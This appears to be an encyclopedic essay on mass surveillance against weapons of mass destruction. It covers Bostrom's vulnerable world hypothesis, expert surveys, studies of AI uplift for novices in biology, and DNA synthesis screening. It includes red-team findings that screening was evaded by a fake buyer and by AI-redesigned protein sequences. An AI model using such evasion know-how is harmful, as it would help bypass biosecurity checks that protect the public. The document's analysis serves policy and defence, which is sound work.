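# Pervasive monitoring against the misuse of dangerous technologies: whether it works and what it costs in civil liberties

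## What pervasive monitoring is and who has proposed it

Pervasive monitoring is the continuous or routine observation of a whole population or environment, without prior suspicion of anyone in it. Examples include cameras that cover every street of a city, air sensors that sample for pathogens around the clock, and software that scans every message on a network. Governments and companies run such systems for many purposes, from traffic control to advertising. Since the early 2000s, some futurists, philosophers and security researchers have also discussed using them to stop individuals or small groups from killing on a mass scale, as the means to do so become cheaper and easier to use. Critics answer that the monitoring would fail, or that the loss of freedom would outweigh the gain in safety.

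### Scope, and what falls outside it

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has a similar definition. Under the consensus recorded in *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig 2014), monitoring is pervasive if it is "indiscriminate and very large scale", whether or not it uses a new technique. The definition applies whatever the motive. A state agency, an advertiser and a criminal gang can all use the same taps, so a protocol cannot block the most malicious of them while allowing the others. ("Attack" is a technical term for defeating the intentions of the people who are communicating, and Farrell and Tschofenig accept that some monitoring of this general kind, such as spam filtering, does good.) Likewise, a system of cameras and sensors built to catch mass murderers watches everybody, and anyone who later takes charge of it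 can use it to do the same.

Targeted surveillance means watching particular people or places for a stated reason, usually with legal authorisation, as when police tap a suspect's telephone under a judge's warrant. Access control uses licences, background checks and locked stores to keep dangerous materials away from most people, and it can work without anyone watching licence-holders afterwards. Investigation after the fact starts from a crime and works backwards.

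In practice these categories overlap. A shop that asks for a licence before it sells a chemical is practising access control, but if it also sends a record of every sale to the police, the police are monitoring all its buyers. Detectives who reconstruct a plot may use bulk collection, which means gathering records about everyone in a system (all telephone calls, say) to search later. So when somebody credits "surveillance" with a success, it helps to find out which of these practices was responsible.

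The proposals address engineered pathogens, chemical weapons, radiological weapons (which scatter radioactive material), tools for cyberattack, and advanced AI. Each requires monitoring different things. A chemical or radiological weapon needs a quantity of a particular material, which a seller can measure or a detector may pick up. A pathogen can start from a tiny sample and then multiply. Malicious code leaves no physical trace beyond an ordinary computer, and an AI model may be used as a weapon itself or to help someone build one of the others. The proposals focus less on nuclear weapons because fissile material is so hard to make that only states have built them.

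### Five things monitoring might do

Suppose a man is growing a dangerous virus in a rented garage. Monitoring might deter him because he expects the police to catch him. It might detect his preparations through a supplier's records or a neighbour's call. It might help to interrupt him if officers reach the garage in time. If he still releases the virus, it might provide a warning so that doctors can treat people and health authorities can isolate the sick. It might also attribute the attack to him.

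These five functions have different requirements, and success at one does not show success at another. Deterrence requires only that people believe in the system, but it does not work on an attacker who intends to die. Detection is useless if nobody reads the alarm or the police have no legal grounds to act on it. Warning can save many lives when a disease takes days to develop, but very few when a nerve agent kills within minutes. Even perfect attribution saves lives only if the attacker was planning more attacks or the arrest deters someone else. A camera network that helped to convict a bomber has therefore shown that it can attribute attacks, but showing that it could have stopped the bomber requires separate evidence.

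Deterrence is also the hardest of the five to check, because nobody can count the attacks that people decided against. Advocates can always claim that monitoring deterred some attacks, which critics can always deny.

### SIMAD: the lone attacker as a scenario

The Millennium Project, an international think tank for futures research, named the feared attacker SIMAD, for "single individual massively destructive". Its *SIMAD and Lone Wolf Terrorism Prospects* traces the word to "The World Wakes Up", a scenario the organisation prepared in 2002, though the text in its *Science and Technology 2025 Global Scenarios* (2012) is dated 2003. In the scenario, a self-proclaimed "Agent of God" kills 25 million people over three months of 2021 with a modified virus, which he makes using common simulation software and a genetic engineering kit stolen from his university.

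In the scenario, the world then tries three approaches. An international science organisation and the UN Security Council lead technical monitoring and intervention, intelligence services run infiltrators and informants, and a third programme combines educational software with security monitoring to spot dangerous people early. Universal monitoring never comes about. Counter-surveillance technology keeps improving, and many treaty negotiators and political leaders are uncomfortable with the idea.

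Some plots still fail. In an example of detecting preparation, villagers tell soldiers that a stranger is trying to get a bus ticket into an area under quarantine for a mutated Ebola virus, and the police arrest him. In an example of interruption, an "off-switch" inside a nanotechnology generator stops the machine before it can fill airports with poison, which works whether or not anyone has identified the attacker. Organised crime syndicates help to catch the attacker in a third case. In the scenarios, the joint education and security programme also prevents attacks wherever it runs, but it disturbs many people. All of this is fiction and no evidence of what would work, but it shows that the people who coined the term were already imagining several separate defences and doubted the world would accept the most complete one.

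### The 2013 survey

Between October and December 2013 the organisation's Israeli branch put the problem to some 50 people from around the world with expertise in a relevant field. It used a Real-Time Delphi, an online questionnaire in which participants can see how the group is answering and revise their own replies. There were 17 questions, 13 of them asking for estimates and ratings and four open-ended. The main numerical answers, as The Millennium Project reported them, were these:

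| Question | Answer | Spread or detail |
|---|---|---|
| Share of terrorist attacks in 2015 that lone attackers would carry out | 25.6% on average | 3% to 65% |
| Year in which a lone attacker might use a weapon of mass destruction | 2033 on average | About half chose 2020 to 2040 |
| Date of a SIMAD attack that kills 100,000 or more | Before 2050, as the average group opinion | Half said after 2075 or never; nobody chose the years between |
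| Field the weapon would come from | Biotechnology and synthetic biology, 57.5% of responses | Computers and communications, 12.8% |
| Share of SIMAD attacks that the suggested strategies might prevent | 53.5% on average | 2% to 100% |

Respondents agreed more on methods. Seventy-one percent rated monitoring purchases of critical materials and monitoring communications and social media as the most effective ways to detect potential attackers. They rated third-party reports, mass psychological screening and genetic screening lower. Among preventive activities, they ranked profiling, eavesdropping and social media monitoring highest. The suggested profile included a fascination with mass killing, but also violent video games, difficulty in social communication, childhood bullying, seizures and skill with firearms. Many harmless people would fit several of those criteria. One respondent instead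 wanted sensors at transit points and supply sources, and thought them much more effective than data sweeps.

Some 62% expected "soft" approaches such as education reform and public awareness campaigns to help in the long term, and 59% opposed withholding scientific papers that a terrorist might use.

The panel split over whether the threat justified intruding on privacy. One member asked, "Who will control the controllers?" The organisers also asked what should be done if a method could identify people who might become violent in the future. About two-thirds of the suggestions involved prison, removal from society, observation or a watch list, and the rest involved rehabilitation, counselling or medical treatment. One respondent objected that a state cannot lock people up for what they might be thinking, and would allow only observation until there was proof of intent.

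The 53.5% figure is weak evidence, though it is the one most likely to be quoted. It averages guesses about attacks that have not happened, and it covers the suggested strategies together, including schooling as well as eavesdropping, so it gives no estimate for monitoring alone. The organisers said that the lack of any consensus was the crucial point, and they warned that the respondents' high confidence was not the same as high probability. Even if the average were right, nearly half of the attacks would still go ahead, which is a poor result when each might kill 100,000 people.

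### The 2016 NATO workshop and the public as detectors

The Millennium Project followed the survey with a book, *Lone Wolf Terrorism Prospects and Potential Strategies to Address the Threat* (2015), which describes an arms race between more destructive weapons and better ways of finding the people who would use them. In July 2016 it discussed the subject at a workshop near Washington, with support from NATO's science programme. According to the project's *What's the Future of Terrorism?*, 25 futurists and security experts from 14 countries took part.

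A second Delphi survey, reported by Glenn and Florescu (2017) in *State of the Future 19.1*, gave 19 measures scores out of ten for effectiveness and for ease of implementation. Robot security guards scored highest for effectiveness at 4.12, followed by software that monitors social media at 4.11. DNA analysis for signs of future violence scored 2.93 and brain imaging 2.41. Glenn and Florescu conclude that no single measure was more than about 40% effective and that almost all of them might flag innocent people (false positives).

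Glenn and Florescu add that the chance of success rises considerably when authorities use several measures at once. But their respondents scored a package of the three or four best measures at 4.31, barely higher than robot guards alone. Combining measures helps only if they miss different people, and cameras and robots at the same airport gate would both miss someone working in a garage.

The workshop's most distinctive idea was to give ordinary citizens a new role in early detection. Its organisers proposed combining this with technology used by the state and with education and public health programmes to reduce the number of would-be attackers. Jerome Glenn, the head of The Millennium Project, said that the public had no part in deterrence during the Cold War but in future "could be on the front line of detecting lone wolves". A contributor to the workshop's book, *Identification of Potential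 Terrorists and Adversary Planning*, argued that if technology empowers very many people to do harm, "many-to-many threats" will need "many-to-many defenses".

Milder proposals included better channels for reporting something odd. One working group went as far as "citizen surveillance", in which people carry personal sensors and everybody shares whatever data might bear on security. The participants expected public outrage at many of the tools under discussion, so they called for a new "social contract" on who may collect information, who may pass it on and to which governments. Another contributor to the book warned that authoritarian governments could use such measures to do more damage to civil liberties than terrorism does.

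The surveys give the idea only modest support. In 2013 the experts rated third-party reports among the less effective means of detection. In 2016 public reporting scored 3.81 for effectiveness, ninth of the 19 measures, though it was rated the easiest to implement. Both results are opinions, so the record of real tips is better evidence.

Some speakers at the workshop talked about what to do once detection of the plotter has failed. The programme, The Millennium Project's *Identification of Potential Terrorists and Adversary Planning* (2016), includes a talk by Sorin Toda, a biometrics scientist, on the fast detection of epidemics. Alexander Yehuda, a specialist in hazard analysis, assumed that nobody can identify and stop every potential terrorist, and discussed how to estimate and reduce the harm from chemical releases.

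### From lone attackers to vulnerable civilisations

Nick Bostrom set out a philosophical case for pervasive monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He suggested that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation may become extremely likely unless policing and global governance grow far stronger. As an example of such policing, he described a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that streams sound and video for computers to analyse. He gave no overall verdict on whether the world should build these policing and governance capacities.

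More recent writers connect the question to advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises surveillance as a possible protection if access to powerful AI is broad, and asks how to design it with the least risk of abuse. One suggestion is to use AI systems as the monitors and wipe their memories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says better surveillance could help find bioterrorists or people plotting a coup, but could also help a regime entrench itself for an extremely long time.

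The first question in judging such a scheme is whether the threat requires watching everyone, or whether watching materials, laboratories and the air would be enough. The next questions are how many alarms there would be and what it would cost to investigate them, how well bulk data collection and cameras have worked, how useful reports from the public are, and what monitoring AI use can add. The remaining questions are about power: how commercial sensors come under state control, what liberty people lose when officials follow the rules, what happens when officials break them, and which safeguards work.

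## Deciding whether a threat requires watching everyone

Most weapons that could kill on a mass scale depend on something scarce, such as enriched uranium or years of training, so a government can watch for that and leave most people alone. Bostrom asks what would happen if somebody invented a weapon that needed nothing scarce, and concludes that only watching everyone would give general protection.

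### "Easy nukes" and the argument behind it

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, physicists learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. In Bostrom's version, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments,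 the banned physicists will wonder what the danger was, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will make the same discovery. The police can seize batteries, but people will hide some. Eventually somebody destroys a city, perhaps out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happens, and others copy the attack.

Without the story, the argument runs:

1. Continued research may produce a technology that lets an individual or a small group cause mass destruction.
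2. Some people would use it even at high cost to themselves, so the threat of punishment will not stop them.
3. Once people know how to make the weapon and the materials are everywhere, no government can withdraw either.
4. No effort to change people's motives will bring the number of willing attackers down to zero.
5. Therefore the only general protection is preventive policing (stopping illegal acts before anyone carries them out) that almost never fails.

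Bostrom calls the people in step 2 the "apocalyptic residual". His vulnerable world hypothesis replaces the "may" in step 1 with "will". If technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people act from a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade. Bostrom points out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were insignificantly small by that standard, so his argument does not support mass surveillance against ordinary terrorism.

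A weapon can meet the standard by being extremely easy to use and moderately destructive, or the other way round. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last long, because only one group would have to succeed.

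### The High-tech Panopticon and what Bostrom claims for it

In Bostrom's Panopticon, everybody wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device that hangs around the neck and has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. When something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to give a better view, and can send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with adequate sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them, and both software and people check that the officers don't abuse the system.

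Bostrom also mentions a partial version, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. This would be closer to targeted surveillance, but it would miss an attacker who wasn't on the list.

Bostrom presents the Panopticon as a reason for stronger surveillance, though readers often take it for a recommendation. He mostly leaves aside the reasons to be weighed against it, including the help surveillance would give to despots and the pressure it would put on people with unpopular beliefs. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He described the tags to a wider audience in a TED talk, *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019). A week later, he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, that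 his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general capacity to survive a black ball would require.

In practice, he suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking key biological materials and equipment, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers, vetting laboratory staff and improving systems for whistleblowers. He warns that these cover only some possible threats and may work only for a time.

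Bostrom's claim is conditional but still strong. He writes that, for general protection, civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Coverage must be worldwide because a pathogen released in an unmonitored country would spread to the monitored ones. Bostrom accepts that other states would then have grounds to complain about a country that refused to take part, even if it did so to protect a constitutional right to privacy. A country that adopted the scheme alone would give up just as much liberty for only part of the protection.

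### Whether a black ball exists

Step 1 concerns technologies that nobody has invented. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) explains why no ordinary test can settle the stronger version of the hypothesis, which says that disaster is close to inevitable. The hypothesis covers all possible future technologies, which are far too many to explore. Inventing a cheap device for ending civilisation would show only that such a device can exist. The danger of a technology also depends on its surroundings. Fire is much easier to deal with where there are fire brigades and fire-resistant materials, and a virus does less harm to people whose immune systems can already fight it.

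Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. On this view, people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Many positions lie between the two views. Nielsen believed in a friendly world for most of his life but now doubts it, and he complains that many technology enthusiasts take it for granted.

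One argument for the friendly view is that if there were an easy way to cause a catastrophe, it would have happened by accident by now. Nielsen answers that random processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the physics or biology can search for dangerous ones deliberately. Experts have also underestimated dangerous technologies. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said that the atomic bomb would never go off.

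So people can judge how plausible the hypothesis is, but they cannot measure its probability. This makes it hard to base policy on the hypothesis, since Bostrom says the strength of his reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to that probability. Someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% should disagree sharply about how much liberty to give up. No experiment will settle their disagreement, although particular technologies are easier to study.

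### How much skill a biological attack still takes

An engineered pathogen comes closer to Bostrom's description than any other foreseeable weapon. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, making a genuinely novel one still takes rare expertise, specialised equipment and years of failed experiments. Much recent research is about whether AI removes the need for that expertise.

AI helps a great deal with work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices using large language models with novices using only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with internet access had attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models working alone often did better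 than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

A randomised trial in a real laboratory gave different results. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial and published it as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, novices attempted five tasks that together serve as a model for recovering a virus from genetic material. Half had AI models from mid-2025 and half had only the internet. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that, of 153 participants, only 5–7% in either group completed the three core tasks, and that the models made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

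*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the trial participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. That could explain why the models did not help the novices, as could the novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing the work. Models released in 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial, though good evidence about the models of 2025, is weak evidence about current ones.

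Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and they warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience to prevent it. This is an informed judgement based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is weaker evidence than a trial. But a trial of novices cannot test their claim about people with a little training.

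People with a lot of training may gain the most from AI. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described five cases in which people had used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the users were scientists and that Anthropic blocked them. A government can concentrate its monitoring on laboratories if AI mainly helps people who already work in them. But if AI begins to guide beginners through the practical work, the number of capable people grows towards the whole population and Bostrom's case becomes much stronger.

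Forecasts give only a rough idea of the danger. In a survey reported by Axios, 272 researchers estimated a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm, even with efforts to reduce the risk. A catastrophe meant anything that kills more than a million people or does $100 billion of damage. A cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify, and a million deaths is less than a thousandth of the toll Bostrom means by devastation.

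### How many people would do it

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He has no data for the figure, but reasons that people are so varied and numerous that some fraction will choose almost any act, however immoral or self-defeating. He also points to al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

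The record of actual attacks looks more comforting. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet its deadliest modern bioattack is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with such risks, says that most people are busy and "don't want to do terrorism."

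This record is weaker evidence against Bostrom's estimate than it seems. About 300,000 people earned American doctorates over thirty years. If one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means, and training in biology makes no difference, the expected number among those 300,000 is 0.3. Attacks by trained biologists should be very rare, as they are. At the same rate, the whole American population would include more than 300 willing attackers, and we cannot infer from the record what they would do if the necessary skill became common.

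A second objection concerns who these people are. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, distinguishes between groups that threaten mass death as leverage and groups that want it for its own sake. Governments can sometimes bargain with the first kind. The second kind is much smaller, and Brewer expects it to be less competent and less well connected. Aum Shinrikyo partly fits this description. It made the nerve agent sarin but botched its release on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people when it might have killed hundreds or more. The reply is that incompetence protects people only while the weapon is hard to use, and step 1 is the assumption that it has become easy.

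Brewer also observes that terrible things already seem possible yet keep not happening. They may be harder than they look, the people who want them may not be very capable, or existing precautions may work better than anyone realises. Nobody knows how much each contributes. The third explanation could support more surveillance if surveillance is what has been working, but it could equally support leaving things as they are.

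### Changing motives

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5% or 10% of the risk. The estimate is low because we know little about how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. It might take one, or it might take a thousand if each could destroy one city. Suppose the possible numbers span three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten (the base-10 logarithm of 2), which is 5–10% of that range. Programmes against radicalisation would help, but they could not remove the threat alone.

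In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that this treats the residual as a fixed group of people, when events create its members. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation. If so, growing surveillance and policing could produce more of the attackers they are supposed to stop.

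A novel cannot show how large this effect is, and Ćirković offers no measurements. If surveillance stops 99% of attackers, the number of would-be attackers must grow a hundredfold to cancel the benefit, but if it stops only half, the number just has to double. The objection is therefore most serious for systems that miss many attackers, which a government would probably build first.

### Steering research and improving defences

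Ćirković's other proposal addresses step 1. People could map the space of possible technologies, find the black balls and leave them in the urn, instead of drawing balls blindly and then policing their use. He compares this to car repair, which looks hopeless to a driver facing thousands of parts but is routine for a mechanic with a mental map of how they fit together.

Bostrom similarly recommends that governments and scientists slow dangerous lines of research relative to protective ones, and he allows that a technology may show signs of danger before anyone invents it. He also warns that risk assessment can itself produce information that helps an attacker. A good map of undiscovered weapons is what a member of the apocalyptic residual would want. Even so, delaying an invention by a few years can be valuable if a defence arrives in the meantime.

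Better defences might make the surveillance unnecessary. Cheap vaccines that doctors could deploy quickly, good masks and cleaner indoor air would all make an engineered pathogen less deadly without watching anyone. Some defenders of rapid technological progress argue for speeding up research in general, so that protective inventions come sooner. One difficulty is that a defence, once invented, still has to reach billions of people and keep working, while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

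Bostrom defines a black ball as a technology that devastates civilisation by default, so anyone who assumes that one exists has already assumed that ordinary defences fail. Step 5 then follows with little further argument. It is harder to show that a real weapon fits the definition. Bostrom thinks that technology to protect against nuclear explosions may never be possible. Whether pathogens fit the definition is an open question, and spending on vaccines and ventilation could ensure that they don't. Brewer worries that a surveillance system that appeared to work would reduce the pressure to spend that money and leave people badly prepared when it failed.

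### Building the system before the threat is visible

Bostrom argues that if governments wait for a black ball to appear before building the Panopticon, the warning may be too short. For example, a laboratory might publish a result and a blogger might work out how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. The authorities would then need to be watching everyone within days or even hours, but a system on that scale would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support for it. The Cold War is a discouraging precedent, since its powers all accepted that nuclear war might destroy them and still managed only limited disarmament over several decades.

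He suggests building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this carries some risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a repressive government finds the system ready for use. But he adds that a careful project in calm times might prevent frightened politicians from starting a more dangerous one in a crisis.

Nielsen would wait longer. He calls the Panopticon an extreme solution, best considered when the hypothesis is very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. He would prefer to explore whether surveillance could strongly guarantee liberty, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". The two positions are hard to reconcile, because by the time Nielsen's conditions hold, it may be too late to build any surveillance system.

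Whether everyone must be watched depends largely on whether a real black ball would arrive without warning. Bostrom says that such a technology might at first require special equipment and expertise, and that it might take several years before an average person could master it. During that period, closer screening of staff in the relevant laboratories would reduce the risk. Research on AI and biology suggests that repeated trials of how far beginners can get could provide a warning. A government could then widen its monitoring in stages as the evidence changed. This approach would not help against a sudden discovery like the one in Bostrom's example.

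Keeping a Panopticon on standby also has a practical weakness. Engineers find a system's faults by running it, so a Panopticon that had been mostly switched off for twenty years would get its first full test during the emergency it was built for.

### Three questions to ask about a particular weapon

Bostrom says that how feasible it is to stop an attack depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from conduct that nobody wants to ban. He does not apply these questions to each weapon. Of the three cases below, only easy nukes would clearly need a camera on everybody.

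In the easiest version of the "easy nukes" scenario, a person builds a bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which gives the police a few hours at most to stop it. Every household already owns the materials, so purchase records are useless and only a camera in the kitchen would help. Software might be able to recognise the particular arrangement of glass, metal and battery. But the people who wrote the software and the officers who reviewed its alarms would need to know what that arrangement looked like, so many of the system's own staff would learn how to build the bomb.

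An engineered pathogen allows more time for detection. In Bostrom's example, five people work for a year and need equipment, supplies and a workspace, any of which might attract notice. The hard part is telling them apart from innocent people, because a camera around a scientist's neck would record someone moving liquid between tubes, which is also what vaccine research looks like. Knowing which organism the scientist is using and what genetic material they ordered is far more informative, and a supplier or laboratory manager can check those without filming anybody. These checks have less of an advantage over filming if AI and cheaper equipment let one person do the work at home with common supplies.

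A cyberattack may take months to prepare, or a few minutes if the attacker uses someone else's tool. Encryption hides much of the activity from anyone watching the network. Bostrom argues that the Panopticon would get around this by filming what people type and what appears on their screens, though it would record little of what a program did while running unattended. Security researchers write and test the same kinds of code to fix weaknesses, so an officer would often have to judge the intentions of the person who wrote it. Attackers can also be in any country, so national monitoring would miss most potential attackers. But Bostrom notes that present cyberattacks are far less destructive than nuclear ones, and many of the people behind them want a ransom. These people have reason to fear arrest, so ordinary policing can deter them in a way that it can't deter the apocalyptic residual.

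## Watching materials, laboratories and the air instead of people

A government can watch the scarce things a weapon depends on instead of watching everyone. It can do this at checkpoints, which are places that a plot has to pass through and where somebody can inspect it, such as a company that makes DNA to order. It can also use environmental sensors, which test air, sewage or passing traffic for traces of the weapon itself. Most of these sensors don't record anyone's identity.

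*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) lists the screening of DNA orders under prevention and biological monitoring under detection. A company that refuses an order may stop a pathogen from being made, while an air sampler can find a pathogen only after somebody has released it.

### What makes a good checkpoint

A checkpoint works best when there are few suppliers, few innocent buyers and no easy substitute. With few suppliers, inspectors can audit all of them, and a buyer whom one company turns away has few others to try. With few innocent buyers, staff have time to look at each one, and an unfamiliar one stands out. If there is a good substitute, a plotter can use it to avoid the checkpoint.

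| | Fissile material | Synthetic DNA | Common chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A small number of large plants, mostly under state control | Hundreds of companies, plus machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory | Factories, farm suppliers, hardware shops and online sellers |
| Innocent buyers | Reactor operators, navies and some research institutes | Most biology laboratories, though few of them order DNA from dangerous organisms | Millions of farmers, businesses and households |
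| Substitutes | None for a nuclear explosion | Natural samples, existing laboratory stocks and changes to a related organism | Many, because different chemicals can do similar harm |

Fissile material passes all three tests. Enrichment plants are expensive and hard to hide, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count the uranium and plutonium at civilian sites in most countries. The control isn't perfect, since police have occasionally caught smugglers with enriched uranium, though in amounts too small for a bomb.

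Tracking materials works badly for common chemicals. Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 with a truck bomb made largely from fertiliser, which farmers buy by the tonne. Records of every fertiliser sale would mostly cover ordinary farming, so governments rely more on sellers to notice odd customers. Some ingredients of chemical weapons have fewer uses, and the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts them into three lists with different levels of inspection. Even these can have innocent uses. For example, one ingredient of mustard gas is also a solvent for ink.

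Synthetic DNA has many suppliers and many innocent buyers, but it has one advantage over fertiliser. A sack of fertiliser looks the same whoever orders it, whereas a DNA sequence usually reveals which organism it comes from. Software can therefore clear nearly all orders at once and leave a few for people to examine. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the main chokepoint for catching misuse because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. (Some writers would treat the computer chips used to train advanced AI as a checkpoint too, since few companies can make them.)

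### How a company screens a DNA order

A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a text file containing a sequence of nucleotides, the four chemical "letters" of DNA. The order is screened before the company builds the molecule and posts it.

The company first checks the customer. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that, under British guidance, the company verifies the customer's identity for every order and asks for updated information every 18 months. A basic check covers the buyer's institution, email address and delivery address. When a reseller places the order, the buyer may not be the user. The US health department's preparedness office (ASPR) therefore recommends, in *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, verifying each recipient of a worrying sequence and keeping records as it changes hands.

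Next, software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It checks the order piece by piece, since a dangerous stretch may sit inside a long harmless one. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the American framework of 2024 was to start with pieces of 200 nucleotides and later go down to 50. Checking shorter pieces makes it harder to slip a dangerous sequence past the software, but shorter pieces also match harmless organisms more often by chance. Dangerous and harmless microbes also share many genes, so the British definition of a sequence of concern excludes any sequence that also occurs in an unregulated organism.

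When a DNA order produces a match, someone with biological training asks the customer what the DNA is for. A team developing an Ebola vaccine has good reasons to order pieces of Ebola virus, and it can point to an employer, a biosafety officer and earlier work. For some organisms, providers following the British guidance ask for proof that the customer may legally possess the sequence.

Finally, the company ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. The customer doesn't get any DNA before the company decides, so screening can stop a plot as well as detect it.

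Screening DNA orders is a form of pervasive monitoring because companies check every customer. But they check people only as buyers of DNA, so people who do not order it are not in the records. Customers do lose some privacy, because the records show who is working on what, often before publication. Some engineers have therefore designed cryptographic methods that screen a sequence without revealing it.

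### Tests of the screening

In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*. A team posing as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered DNA from 38 providers, and 36 shipped fragments that together would have been enough to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Those 36 providers included 12 of the 13 companies tested from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening.

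In the test, the companies' checks on both the sequences and the customer failed about 95% of the time against a buyer who was trying to evade them. Screening may still stop a careless or impulsive buyer. The test did not show that the buyer could have made the virus, which takes further laboratory skill.

AI gives people another way to evade screening. Researchers have used machine learning to design proteins that should work like known dangerous ones but have sequences different enough to escape the comparison. Major providers updated their software in response. Zakaria and colleagues add that in later tests with fragments of redesigned sequences, performance varied between screening tools and the fragments remained difficult to detect.

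Many companies may not screen at all. Of more than 700 known providers worldwide, only 69 have a screening system that outsiders can identify. The number that screen is probably higher, because a company can screen without advertising it. Most of the large companies, which fill many of the orders, do screen. But researchers interviewed in 15 African countries said their suppliers did little or no screening.

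In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) describe what their organisation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers would recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and easily, and a plotter would not be able to tell which companies were lax.

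Suppose the world just meets those targets, that the 90% applies to the companies that screen, and that a plotter chooses companies at random. Each order then has a 72% chance of failing (0.8 × 0.9). If refusal is the only consequence, the plotter can keep trying, and after five companies has an 81% chance of obtaining the DNA. If every refusal also produces a report, the police have a 72% chance of hearing of the plotter before any company ships the DNA. A report can therefore be more useful than the refusal itself, if somebody follows it up. The calculation makes the generous assumption that each company's failures are independent. In practice, many companies use similar databases, so a sequence that gets past one is likely to get past others.

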